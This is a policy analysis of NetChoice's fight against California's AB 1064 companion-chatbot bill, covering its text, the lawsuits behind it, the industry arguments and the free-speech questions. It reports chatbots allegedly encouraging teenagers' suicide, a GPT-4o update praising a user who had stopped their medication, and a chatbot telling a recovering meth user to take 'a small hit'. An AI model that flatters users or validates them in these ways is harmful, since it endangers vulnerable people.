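# NetChoice's opposition to California's AB 1064 on companion chatbots for minors

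## What AB 1064 would have required, and who NetChoice is

AB 1064, the Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act, was a California bill about companion chatbots, AI systems that simulate a continuing humanlike relationship with users. It would have barred companies from offering anyone under 18 a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of any of six kinds of harmful behavior. The legislature passed it in September 2025. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it, and he did so in October. He signed a milder bill, SB 243, and promised a new bill for the following year. In September 2026 he signed SB 1119.

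Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly's privacy committee, wrote AB 1064. NetChoice's letter of September 29, 2025, asked for vetoes of AB 1064 and four other bills. In *One Big Beautiful Veto Request*, Lilly (2025), who signed the letter, objected mainly that AB 1064 was vague, would push companies to withdraw useful products from children, and invited a First Amendment challenge.

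### NetChoice and its members

NetChoice is a nonprofit based in Washington, D.C., that has represented online businesses for more than two decades. Its general counsel, Bartlett Cleland (2024), described its work to a federal court in the sworn *Declaration of Bartlett Cleland in Support of Plaintiff NetChoice's Motion*. Staff lobby at the federal and state levels, testify on bills and send comments to regulators. Members help the board and the chief executive decide which legislation to take up.

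The association also sues states, usually arguing that a law violates the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. NetChoice's *About Us* page lists an early case against Maine over limits on minors' use of online services. NetChoice won an injunction, and Maine repealed the law in 2010. In May 2025 NetChoice (2025) asked a federal court to block a Georgia law restricting minors' access to websites, citing earlier rulings against other states. An undated tally on NetChoice's website lists 17 ongoing lawsuits, two Supreme Court victories and 530 testimonies. A governor who signs a bill that NetChoice asked him to veto therefore has good reason to expect a lawsuit.

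Cleland's declaration, filed in November 2024, lists 37 NetChoice members, citing NetChoice's website. Five offered chatbots or AI assistants to the public: Google (Gemini), Meta (Meta AI), Snap (My AI), Amazon (Alexa) and X, which carried Grok. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Character Technologies, which runs the companion service Character.AI, are not listed. The list predates the veto request by ten months, but NetChoice's May 2026 complaint against Nebraska (NetChoice, 2026) again names Meta, Snap and Google's YouTube, so those three companies very probably belonged throughout 2025. MediaPost's *Tech Group Sues Virginia Over Law Limiting Teens' Social Media Use* also lists Google, Meta and Snap as members. The 2024 list is the only evidence for Amazon's and X's membership.

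### The Setzer and Raine lawsuits

Two deaths helped prompt the bill. One was that of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide after forming a romantic and sexual attachment to a Character.AI character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, Google and others. She alleges that the chatbot made sexual advances to her son, failed to warn her of his suicidal thoughts and encouraged him to act on them, according to staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025).

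The other case concerns ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot that is not sold mainly as a companion. Adam Raine died by suicide at 16. According to the California Legislature's staff analysis *Governor's Veto AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), the lawsuit *Raine v. OpenAI* alleges that he became emotionally dependent on ChatGPT over several months, and that the chatbot validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from turning to his family.

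Neither lawsuit had reached trial when the legislature voted. The bill's findings, which give the reasons for it, use the word "allegedly" for both cases but state as fact that companion chatbots had already caused documented harm to children. The Raine case became public only in late August 2025, six months after Bauer-Kahan introduced the bill, so it could not have prompted the bill, but it helps explain the final text, which had to cover products like ChatGPT to address that case.

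NetChoice had already sided with the defendants in Garcia's lawsuit. In June 2025, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress (2025), another technology-industry association, filed a brief supporting Google's request for an immediate appeal. They argued that selling ordinary cloud services to Character Technologies could not make Google liable for aiding a wrong. In a second brief, they supported Character Technologies, which was not on the 2024 member list, in seeking an early appeal on whether the First Amendment protects the output of generative AI. If it does not, the constitutional objection to AB 1064 is much weaker.

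### How the bill narrowed

In April 2025 AB 1064 was a general scheme for AI and children. It would have created a nine-member standards board, with three members each from the governor, the Senate and the Assembly, and given the board until January 1, 2028 to write regulations. The board would have sorted AI products into four levels of risk, an approach that Bauer-Kahan's staff modeled on the European Union's AI Act. The products in the top level were off limits to children:

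- companion chatbots that could foreseeably attempt therapy, cause a harmful emotional attachment or manipulate a child into harmful behavior;
- systems that collected children's biometric data, such as face or voice prints, beyond confirming identity with a parent's consent;
- systems that gave children a "social score", a rating of their behavior or character that could count against them elsewhere;
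- systems that assessed a child's emotional state outside medical care;
- systems that scraped images of children's faces without a parent's consent.

Products one level down, including software used to grade or discipline pupils or to target advertisements at children, could have stayed on the market if their developers assessed the risks before and after release. Developers would also have had to pay for outside audits, label their products, report incidents and list each product in a public registry.

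Most of these provisions were gone by the May 23 version. Common Sense Media, the children's media group that sponsored the bill, attributed the cuts to the state's budget problems. Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee described the May version in *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025) as having no board. It simply prohibited the most dangerous products and restricted the use of children's personal information to train AI. In July, after the industry objected to the training rules, Bauer-Kahan agreed to drop the requirement to get consent before training on children's data.

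The largest cut came on September 5. The California Senate Rules Committee's floor analysis, *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025), records that Senate amendments removed the restriction on training, the protections for whistleblowers and every kind of product except companion chatbots. Limiting the bill to companion chatbots also removed its provisions on biometric data, social scoring, emotion assessment and face scraping. The amendments drew on a New York law to redefine a companion chatbot by what the system does. The earlier definition had depended partly on whether people would foreseeably use the system to meet social needs.

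The final version also replaced one kind of prohibited conduct. The spring versions had listed causing a harmful emotional attachment, but the final list has flattery and the pursuit of engagement instead, even though the findings discuss attachment at length.

The Senate passed the final text 31 to 6, and the Assembly agreed to it 60 to 8. Both votes exceeded the two-thirds needed to override a veto. The Assembly had passed an earlier version 59 to 12 on June 2, and three members who voted against it then (Castillo, Dixon and Sanchez) supported the narrower text in September. The Senate's list of opponents as of September 8 includes the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, but not NetChoice. NetChoice may have lobbied privately before then, but its documented opposition to this bill starts with the letter to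 the governor.

### The text that reached the governor

The final wording survives in AGORA's *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI legislation. It defines a companion chatbot as a generative AI system with a natural language interface that simulates a sustained humanlike relationship by doing all of three things:

1. It retains information from earlier sessions, and the user's preferences, to personalize the interaction and keep it going.
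2. It asks emotion-based questions that nobody prompted and that go beyond answering the user.
3. It sustains an ongoing dialogue about matters personal to the user.

A system with only two of these features fell outside the definition. The bill also excluded systems that a business used solely for customer service or internal work, and systems "solely designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. The word "solely" narrowed these exclusions a good deal, since a chatbot marketed for both research and conversation would not have qualified.

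The central rule applied to the operator, meaning any person, company or public agency that makes a companion chatbot available to users. An operator could not offer one to a child in California unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of any of the following:

1. encouraging the child toward self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating;
2. offering mental health therapy without a licensed professional directly supervising, or discouraging the child from seeking help from a professional or suitable adult;
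3. encouraging the child to harm others or break the law;
4. engaging in erotic or sexually explicit interactions with the child;
5. putting validation of the user's beliefs, preferences or desires ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety;
6. optimizing for engagement in a way that overrides the safeguards against the first five.

The list is closed, so a court could not have added a seventh behavior. Its fifth item concerns sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to validate what the user believes or wants even when that is false or unsafe. The California Legislature's staff summarized this item as "excessive sycophancy", but the item does not contain the word "excessive". As written, it would have covered any chatbot foreseeably capable of ordinary flattery at the expense of accuracy.

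The standard is also strict because it covers what a chatbot could foreseeably do, so an operator could break the law before any child was harmed. The bill does not define "foreseeably", set a tolerable rate of failure or offer a defense to operators who took reasonable precautions. The May version had required only "reasonable steps" to keep children away from products not intended for them. Developers of language models can make bad answers rarer, but they can seldom show that no conversation will produce one. The law's strictness in practice would have depended on whether courts read "foreseeably capable" as "conceivably able" or as something closer to "likely, given what the operator knew".

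For its first year, until January 1, 2027, the bill would have counted a user as a child only if the operator actually knew that the user was one. After that, an operator would have had to treat a user as a child unless it had reasonably determined otherwise. The bill prescribed no method, but in practice operators would have needed to estimate or verify users' ages (age assurance). Bauer-Kahan took this two-stage rule from SB 976, California's 2024 law on "addictive" social media feeds. NetChoice was already suing to block SB 976, and Cleland had objected in that case that checking everyone's age burdens adults' access to lawful speech as well as minors'.

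The attorney general could seek $25,000 for each violation, along with attorney's fees and a court order to stop the violations. The bill did not specify whether one unsafe chatbot offered to a thousand children counted as one violation or a thousand. It also created a private right of action, which allowed a child who had suffered actual harm from a violation, or a parent on the child's behalf, to sue for compensation, punitive damages and legal costs.

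### A general-purpose chatbot and a 15-year-old

Suppose a 15-year-old uses a general-purpose chatbot for homework, and it stores what she says about a quarrel with a friend. When she opens it the next week to ask about algebra, it first asks whether she still feels lonely, and they return to the subject for several days. The chatbot has shown all three features in the definition. Its usefulness for homework does not exempt it, because its maker did not design and market it solely for research or technical help. Legislative staff also read the definition as covering general-purpose chatbots that simulate sustained relationships, including the version of ChatGPT in the Raine case.

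The operator would then have had to consider the six behaviors, such as whether the chatbot could foreseeably applaud the girl if she said she planned to skip meals for a week. Staff noted that in spring 2025 OpenAI withdrew part of an update to its GPT-4o model four days after release because it flattered users and validated them inappropriately. According to the bill's findings, safeguards also weaken over long conversations. Given this evidence, an operator would struggle to call such a reply unforeseeable.

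Instead of excluding minors, the operator could have switched off unprompted emotional questions for users under 18. The chatbot would still remember the girl and discuss her friend if she raised the matter, but it would lack the second feature and so fall outside the bill. This fits the claim in Bauer-Kahan's fact sheet, the California State Assembly's *Protecting Children from Harmful AI Chatbots*, that the bill did not affect learning uses. The bill does not specify how many stray questions about feelings would bring a chatbot back within the definition.

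### What SB 243 requires instead

SB 243, by Senator Steve Padilla, lets minors use companion chatbots but requires operators to follow certain procedures. The table compares the two bills. Its information on AB 1064 comes from the bill's text, and its information on SB 243 comes from Newsom's veto message and the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California's leadership in protecting children* (2025).

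| Subject | AB 1064 (vetoed) | SB 243 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | No access for children if the chatbot could foreseeably encourage either | Protocols to detect and respond to users' expressions of either |
| Sexual content | No access if sexually explicit interactions are foreseeable | Operators must keep minors from seeing sexually explicit images from the chatbot |
| Therapy | No access if unsupervised therapy is foreseeable | No duty in Newsom's summaries; separate legislation bars chatbots from posing as health professionals |
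| Sycophancy | No access if foreseeable at the cost of accuracy or safety | No duty in Newsom's summaries |
| Engagement | No access if optimizing for it could foreseeably override safeguards | Periodic reminders to minors to take a break |
| Disclosure that the chatbot is AI | None | Required |
| Reports to the state | None | Self-harm protocols, and counts of referrals to crisis services, go to the Department of Public Health |

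An earlier draft of SB 243 was closer to AB 1064 on engagement. As of July 2025, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the bill still required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from using unpredictable rewards and other inducements to keep users chatting. Newsom did not mention this duty in his summaries of the signed law. If SB 243's definition covers the chatbot in the example above, the 15-year-old keeps her access to it, including the questions about loneliness. The operator must then tell her that she is talking to an AI, remind her to take breaks, and have a protocol for responding if she mentions suicide.

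## NetChoice's letter to the governor, argument by argument

Zachary Lilly, NetChoice's deputy director of state and federal affairs, devoted most of the five-page letter to three bills about social media and app stores. AB 56 required social media platforms to show health warnings, AB 1043 required devices and app stores to send apps a user's age bracket, and SB 771 created liability for content that could aid hate crimes. AB 1064 came near the end, with SB 7, a bill on employers' use of AI. Lilly compared these two with SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Newsom had vetoed the year before.

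NetChoice argued against all five bills that an unconstitutional law protects no one, because courts strike it down after its sponsors have taken the credit. It repeated this in a press release the next day, without adding anything specific to AB 1064. The argument assumes that somebody would sue and win. A lawsuit was at least likely, and NetChoice has since asked a federal court to strike down AB 56, according to Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*.

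### Vague harms and withdrawn products

Lilly called the harms in AB 1064 "so nebulous" that many AI companies would probably stop offering anything aimed at children, and argued that Californians would then lose AI tools for education, mental health and reducing violence.

Most of the harms are fairly specific. The list of six behaviors is closed, and an operator can recognize encouragement of self-harm or a sexually explicit conversation. The items on flattery and engagement are harder to define. But the main uncertainty comes from the "not foreseeably capable" standard, which Lilly did not mention. That standard might have led even a company that understood every item to withdraw its chatbot.

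The bill would have affected Lilly's three kinds of tool differently. A tutoring program that never asks unprompted about a pupil's feelings is not a companion chatbot under the bill, so its maker could have kept offering it. The same is true of most conceivable programs for reducing violence. Lilly was closer to right about mental health tools, because a chatbot for anxious teenagers would very likely meet the definition. The bill would then have barred it from offering therapy without a licensed professional's direct supervision, as Bauer-Kahan intended. That would have been a loss only if unsupervised chatbot therapy does teenagers more good than harm, and Lilly offered no evidence that it does.

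Bauer-Kahan replied on her California State Assembly page that the bill was "not going after these learning benefits". However, the page still describes the bill's earlier definition of a companion chatbot, so it is a better guide to her intentions than to the effect of the final text.

Companies' later conduct suggests how they respond to legal pressure. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), a staff analysis of the following year's bill, lists their safety measures. After several lawsuits, Character.AI, a specialist companion service, announced in October 2025 that it would ban users under 18. OpenAI, Meta, Google and Snap, which offer general-purpose chatbots, kept their teenage users and added parental controls or content limits, which counts against Lilly's prediction about educational tools. But none of these companies faced a rule as strict as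 AB 1064's, so their conduct probably understates how much they would have withdrawn under it.

### Common Sense Media's evidence of harm

Lilly also wrote that AB 1064 "imagines harms". Common Sense Media, the bill's sponsor, had presented its evidence to the contrary in a fact sheet, *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids*. The fact sheet reported that nearly three-quarters of teenagers had tried AI companions by May 2025 and over half used them regularly. About a third used them for social purposes and often found the conversations as satisfying as those with real friends. Roughly a third of users reported negative experiences.

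The fact sheet omits the sample size and the wording of the questions. Its "negative experiences" include discomfort at a chatbot's behavior and also choosing to confide serious matters in AI instead of people, which is not always harmful. Estimates of use also vary. A report by Minnesota's attorney general, cited by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, found that about half of teenagers used companion chatbots, 24% of them at least weekly and 11% daily. Both sets of figures show that many teenagers use these products, but not how often the products cause serious harm.

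Common Sense Media also tested Character.AI, Replika, Nomi and Meta AI for risks, in research it describes as joint work with Stanford. It concluded that the chatbots "easily produce" harmful sexual content, stereotypes and dangerous advice. The fact sheet does not give the number of test conversations or explain how hard the testers pushed, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it. A failure rate would have mattered less than usual under AB 1064, because an operator can hardly call dangerous advice unforeseeable once a published test has shown its chatbot giving such advice.

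Better evidence on flattery came after the veto, in a study by Cheng and colleagues that *Science* published in March 2026 and the committee's staff summarized. AI answers validated deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49% more often than answers from people recruited online. Even one conversation with a sycophantic AI made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair conflicts, and more convinced that they were right. The comparison with people makes this study more informative than the sponsor's figures. Lilly was wrong to call the harms imaginary, but there is much better evidence on how widespread the risky behavior is than on how many children it injures.

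### Children using products built for adults

Lilly argued that the bill could make children less safe because, if companies withdrew their products for children, children would instead use versions designed for adults alone. Lilly wrote that "little can be done, practically," to keep young people away from these.

The bill's age rule would have done little to address this argument in 2026. Under the actual-knowledge test, a 14-year-old could have entered a false birth date and used the adult chatbot without putting its operator in breach. The stricter test from 2027 would have addressed it better, since a tick box would probably not have counted as a reasonable age check.

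Some children would still have passed a reasonable age check. AB 1064 would have treated them as adults, so they would have had none of its protections, but they would have kept SB 243's self-harm protocols, which cover users of every age. Lilly's argument is therefore sound for these children but much weaker for everyone else after 2026.

It also fits poorly with NetChoice's opposition to AB 1043 in the same letter. AB 1043, which became law, lets parents set up a child's phone or computer to send apps the child's age bracket, starting in 2027. Developers must treat this signal as the main indicator of age, which gives them one practical way to keep children off adult products. Lilly objected that app stores would have to collect and store detailed personal data, which hackers and predators could exploit, and that the bill's real purpose was to restrict lawful content. The signal also depends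 on parents setting up the device correctly. As of July 2026 it did not extend to websites, so a child could get around it by opening the chatbot in a browser. A further bill, AB 1856, proposed to add websites.

### The "factual accuracy" clause

Lilly wrote that AB 1064 banned companion chatbots for minors unless they could "prioritize factual accuracy". Lilly argued that the government would then decide what is true, and that platforms would have to remove expressions of faith that nobody can fact-check.

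The quoted phrase is not in the final text that AGORA reproduces. The clause concerns "prioritizing validation of the user's beliefs, preferences, or desires over factual accuracy" or over the child's safety. The California Legislature analysis from September 2025 has the same wording. Lilly presented a ban on putting validation ahead of accuracy or safety as a general duty to put accuracy first.

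Suppose an 11-year-old tells a companion chatbot that she believes God hears her prayers, and asks if that's true. On Lilly's reading, the chatbot has to put accuracy first. A plain "yes" is risky because nobody can verify it, so a cautious operator might have the chatbot reply that there is no evidence for it, or stop it from discussing religion with children at all.

Under the bill's actual wording, the chatbot could tell her that many believers are sure of it, that other people disagree, and that her parents might be good people to ask. That answer would not validate her at the expense of accuracy. Even a plain "yes" would probably be lawful, because a court could find a violation only if the chatbot had put validating her ahead of an established fact, and American courts do not rule on whether religious doctrines are true.

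The clause is harder to apply if the girl says that scripture proves the Earth is 6,000 years old and the chatbot agrees in order to please her. The chatbot has put her belief ahead of a fact, and the clause has no exception for religion, so a court could end up judging the accuracy of a religious statement, as Lilly warned. If she says that God will cure her diabetes and that she is stopping her insulin, a chatbot that applauds her breaks the rule by putting her belief ahead of her safety, and a court can decide that without considering theology.

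The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which led a separate coalition against the bill, raised the case of a seven-year-old who asks ChatGPT whether Santa is real. According to *Governor's Veto AB 1064* (2025), it also asked whether a chatbot should coldly give the facts to a child who wants to know if a sick parent will die. The Santa example is good because saying yes puts the child's wishes ahead of accuracy. The sick-parent example is weaker because a chatbot can answer gently, or decline to predict, without validating anything false.

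Lilly's objection therefore still holds in a narrower form. Because the clause joins accuracy and safety with "or", a harmless falsehood would have been enough to trigger it. The June 2026 version of SB 1119 avoids this problem. It defines "sycophantic" as validating a user's preferences or desires mainly to increase engagement, and prohibits this only where it is likely to substantially impair the user's autonomy or choices. The definition does not mention beliefs or factual accuracy.

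### Investment

The economic argument covers AB 1064 and SB 7 together. Lilly argued that signing bills "essentially barring the adoption of AI" would signal to investors that they should send their money to other states, at a time of record budget deficits. Lilly's only figure, $524 million to $1 billion a year in compliance costs, comes from a California Chamber of Commerce analysis of SB 7. The letter has no estimate for AB 1064.

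This is the weakest of the four arguments. AB 1064 covered only one kind of chatbot and only users under 18, so it was far from a ban on adopting AI. Because it applied according to where the child lived, a company would have had the same duties toward children in California whether it stayed in San Francisco, moved to Austin, or had always been in Austin. An investor might still have taken the bill as a sign of more regulation to come, but Lilly offered no evidence of that.

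Other states have since passed their own laws. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, count twelve states with companion chatbot laws, including Georgia, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska. Nine of the laws take effect in 2027. These laws make it less plausible that investors could escape regulation of these products by leaving California. But they mostly require disclosures, safeguards for minors and crisis protocols, so they do not show that other states would have copied AB 1064's stricter rule.

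The state's Department of Justice expected to spend about $500,000 or less on enforcement, according to *Governor's Veto AB 1064*. The cost to the courts was unknown but potentially significant.

### Children's right to receive information

Lilly based the First Amendment objection to AB 1064 only on the accuracy clause. A lawsuit could have gone much further, starting with children's own rights. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. It held that minors have First Amendment rights, and that a state may not keep ideas from them merely because it thinks the ideas are harmful. Such a law must pass strict scrutiny, meaning it must serve a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary. California had relied on studies linking violent games to aggression, but the Court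 found that the studies did not prove the games caused it.

Branum, interviewed for Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, compared the lawsuits against chatbot companies to *Brown*. That precedent would have made AB 1064 hard for California to defend. Preventing suicide is surely a compelling interest, but NetChoice could have pointed to SB 243 as a less restrictive law with the same aim. Common Sense Media's survey has the same weakness as the studies in *Brown*. California could have answered that a video game is a finished work, the same for every buyer, while a companion chatbot writes its replies for one child and may urge that child toward self-harm.

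Courts have also become more willing to uphold limits on what minors can access online. In 2025 the Supreme Court allowed Texas to require age checks on pornography sites. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld Ohio's law restricting minors' use of social media. Masnick and Gellis, in *Netchoice stories*, criticize the Ohio ruling as the product of a moral panic and warn that approval of age checks is spreading beyond pornography. Neither case involved chatbots, but both would have made a challenge to AB 1064's age rule less certain to succeed.

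### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

*Brown* concerned games that people had written. With a chatbot, a court also has to consider whether the output is anyone's speech. The closest Supreme Court case is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association challenged Texas and Florida laws that limited how social media companies could remove or rank posts. The Court sent the cases back to the lower courts for more analysis, but the majority generally agreed that the First Amendment protects a platform's editorial decisions even when algorithms carry them out.

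Justice Amy Coney Barrett qualified this in a concurring opinion, which does not bind other courts. She wrote that the First Amendment protects the result when an algorithm simply applies a choice that people have made about what to express. But she doubted that a human being has made an expressive choice when a company leaves a large language model to decide what to remove.

A developer can argue that deciding how agreeable a chatbot should be is an expressive choice, like deciding on the tone of a magazine. But the more deliberately it makes that choice, the easier it is to foresee that the chatbot will flatter users. Calling sycophancy an unintended effect of training would give the developer a better excuse under AB 1064, but would weaken its claim to protection under Barrett's reasoning.

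The first court to consider whether a companion chatbot's output is speech left the question open. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss Megan Garcia's lawsuit over her son's death. The defendants had compared Character.AI's characters with characters in video games and with people on social media, according to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*. Conway wrote that they had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM" are speech, as Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025) reports. She was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage". However, she allowed Character Technologies to assert its users' right to receive that output, according to Cheddar's *Judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights*.

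The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression called Conway's analysis in the order "cursory" in its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that the ruling "misses the mark". The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the order.

The part about users probably matters more for a challenge to AB 1064. Garcia sued for compensation after a death. AB 1064 would have kept all minors away from certain products in advance, so a challenger could have argued from the rights of the teenagers who wanted to use them. That argument can succeed even if a chatbot has no speech rights and its maker expresses nothing through it.

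Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took the opposite side in July 2026. They wrote that the First Amendment allows the state to stop an AI that operates on its own, at least until a higher authority rules otherwise, a position they took from the law professor Cass Sunstein. They reasoned that a programmer determines what traditional software will output, while a language model infers its own rules from data and produces text that nobody chose. They also doubted that children's right to information extends to text that a machine generates to keep them engaged.

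The staff work for a committee that Bauer-Kahan chairs, and they were analyzing a successor to her bill, so their opinion is not neutral. They also say that Conway rejected the First Amendment defense, but her order did not go that far. They quote Sunstein's warning that restricting an AI's speech might violate the rights of human beings. They also acknowledge that a model's output may reflect the views of people who carefully shape it, and that courts would struggle to decide when it does.

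### Newer rulings

Courts had given no definitive answer by July 2, 2026, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?*. Two later rulings bear on the question but don't settle it. In August a federal court in San Jose refused requests from several large technology companies in a social media case. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), which strongly criticizes the decision, describes it as protecting a platform's choice to block speech but not its choice to recommend speech. If other courts adopt that distinction, *Moody* will be less useful to chatbot companies.

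In September a federal court in Minnesota declined to block a state law against AI tools that create fake nude images. Elon Musk's company xAI had challenged the law on First Amendment grounds. The court relied mainly on xAI's delay in suing and the lack of irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, and xAI has appealed.

Two Florida cases could produce a more direct answer. A widow is suing OpenAI over a mass shooting at Florida State University, and Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that she disputes the company's First Amendment defense. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that the state's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors at all. That ban would go further than AB 1064, which allowed minors to use any chatbot that met its standard.

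A court could have struck down part of AB 1064 and kept the rest, because the bill provided that its remaining parts would stand if one proved invalid. The committee's staff argued in 2026 that their bill mostly covered statements that would probably expose a human adult to criminal or civil liability if made to a child. That argument is a strong defense of AB 1064's rules on sexual conversations and on encouraging suicide, but it does not work for flattery, since an adult who tells a child a comforting falsehood breaks no law. The accuracy clause was therefore the part most likely to be struck down, and Lilly was right to target it, despite misquoting it. Whether the other rules would have survived depends largely on whether courts come to treat a chatbot's replies to a child as speech the child has a right to receive.

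## The industry coalition, the child-safety campaign and the veto

NetChoice joined the fight over AB 1064 late. Five other business groups had opposed the bill in the legislature for months, and they asked Newsom for a veto ten days before NetChoice did. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) led them. Its September 19 letter, *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan) Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025), also carried the signatures of TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce, CalBroadband and the Civil Justice Association of California, which campaigns to limit lawsuits against businesses.

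### NetChoice's absence from the record

In April 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed seven opponents: these five, Chamber of Progress, and the Software and Information Industry Association. The Senate Judiciary Committee in July and the Senate Rules Committee at the end of August listed the same groups without the software association, and NetChoice is not on any of the three lists.

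CalMatters' *NetChoice*, an entry in a database of testimony and positions on California bills, shows no testimony by a NetChoice lobbyist after June 2024, months before Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1064. It does record 24 positions that NetChoice took in the 2025–26 session, so the association was active in Sacramento. NetChoice wrote in September that it had "repeatedly warned" California lawmakers, but it was discussing all five bills in its letter. *Gov. Newsom Slaps a Warning Label, New ID Checks on Free Speech*, NetChoice's press release after the veto, mentions cautioning the legislature before passage only about AB 56 and AB 1043. None of these records shows earlier work against AB 1064. Only NetChoice's lobbying disclosures to the state could settle whether it held private meetings about the bill.

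Other groups also represented some of NetChoice's members in Sacramento. *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that Google, Apple and Amazon help fund Chamber of Progress. *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that TechNet's members include Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Which chatbots the definition covered

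The coalition argued that the bill's definition of a companion chatbot might cover effectively all chatbots. Nearly every chatbot retains some context, it wrote, and most will discuss personal matters if the user raises them. The remaining criterion was asking unprompted "emotion-based" questions, a term the bill does not define. The coalition reasoned that a chatbot that asks whether a user needs anything is asking about a desire, which can count as an emotion.

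That last step is unconvincing, and the definition also required the system to simulate a sustained humanlike relationship. The coalition's better example was a chatbot that prompts a child to keep a journal about their mental state, a practice mental health professionals often recommend. If the chatbot also remembered earlier entries and discussed them with the child, it could well have qualified as a companion chatbot under the bill.

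The drafters wanted the definition to cover general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, but they added some of this breadth late. According to the California Senate Rules Committee's summary, the August 29 text covered only chatbots with a persona that offered companionship or purported to provide therapy. That definition probably would not have covered an ordinary assistant. A week later the drafters replaced it with the New York wording to make regulation more uniform.

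A broad definition matters less when it carries light duties. TechNet complained that SB 243's definition also covered general-purpose models, according to the Daily Journal's *Tech groups ask Newsom to veto child chatbot restriction bills* (2025). CCIA nevertheless came to support SB 243 as the more reasonable bill.

The coalition had also tried to show in April that emotional chatbots can help children. It cited a 2022 study by Liu and colleagues in which a chatbot discussed books with elementary school pupils, asked how they felt about the books and described simulated feelings of its own. Pupils who used it saw more value in the reading activity than a control group did. The coalition reported no effect on how well they read. This chatbot might also have fallen outside the final definition, since it discussed books rather than matters personal to the child.

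### Whether any operator could comply

The coalition had a stronger objection to the "not foreseeably capable" standard. It saw no clear way for a general-purpose model to comply except by excluding everyone under 18. Its example was a chatbot that gives weight-loss tips to a child who has not disclosed an eating disorder. The coalition claimed that the operator would be liable. That is doubtful, because the bill prohibited *encouraging* disordered eating, and ordinary advice given without knowledge of the illness is hard to describe as encouragement.

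The California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025) includes a case, recorded by legislative staff, from when OpenAI's now-withdrawn GPT-4o update was live. A user told the chatbot they had stopped taking medication and begun a spiritual awakening, and it replied, "I am so proud of you." A similar reply to a child is now foreseeable, even if later models produce one very rarely.

Staff answered that chatbots flatter users because developers train models by rewarding responses that users like in the short term. They cited an experiment by Williams and colleagues in which a chatbot advised a fictional taxi driver trying to quit methamphetamine to take "a small hit" to get through the week. Bauer-Kahan told Lima-Strong that the bill required chatbots for children to be "safe by design".

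The two sides disagreed about whether training can remove these behaviors or only make them rarer. If it can remove them, AB 1064 was a safety standard that companies could meet before offering their products to children. If it can't, a strict reading of the standard would have kept most companion chatbots away from minors permanently. The April version moved an otherwise prohibited product into the permitted "high-risk" class if a child's health or safety strictly required it, so committee staff concluded that the bill banned no AI product outright. The exclusions in the final bill contain nothing similar.

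Supporters had also called the bill a ban. In July, Common Sense Media (2025) announced that it "would ban AI companions" for minors, along with other dangerous systems. By September the bill was narrower, and the sponsor's fact sheet, *LEAD for Kids Act*, described it as restricting children's access unless operators had guardrails. The fact sheet's description is closer to the final text, but the July announcement made the industry's case easier to argue.

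### Age checks and private lawsuits

The coalition argued that developers can foresee that some children will lie about their age, so they would either impose intrusive age checks or keep their chatbots out of California. The coalition misread the final bill, which applied foreseeability to the chatbot's behavior. An operator that reasonably but wrongly determined that a user was an adult would not have broken the law.

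The argument dates from August, when the bill was different. The coalition carried over other outdated material, including a complaint about tech support chatbots, even though it had thanked lawmakers a page earlier for excluding customer service. Its privacy concern still applies to the bill's stricter age rule, which would start in 2027. On September 9 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that NetChoice could not block similar age rules in SB 976, according to the Daily Journal. That ruling weakened the legal objection to age checks but did not reduce the privacy risk of collecting the data.

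Megan Stokes, CCIA's state policy director, also objected that the bill treated everyone under 18 alike, when many other laws set different rules for teenagers and younger children. This criticism is fair, because a rule against indulging a child's false beliefs means something different for a seven-year-old than for a 17-year-old.

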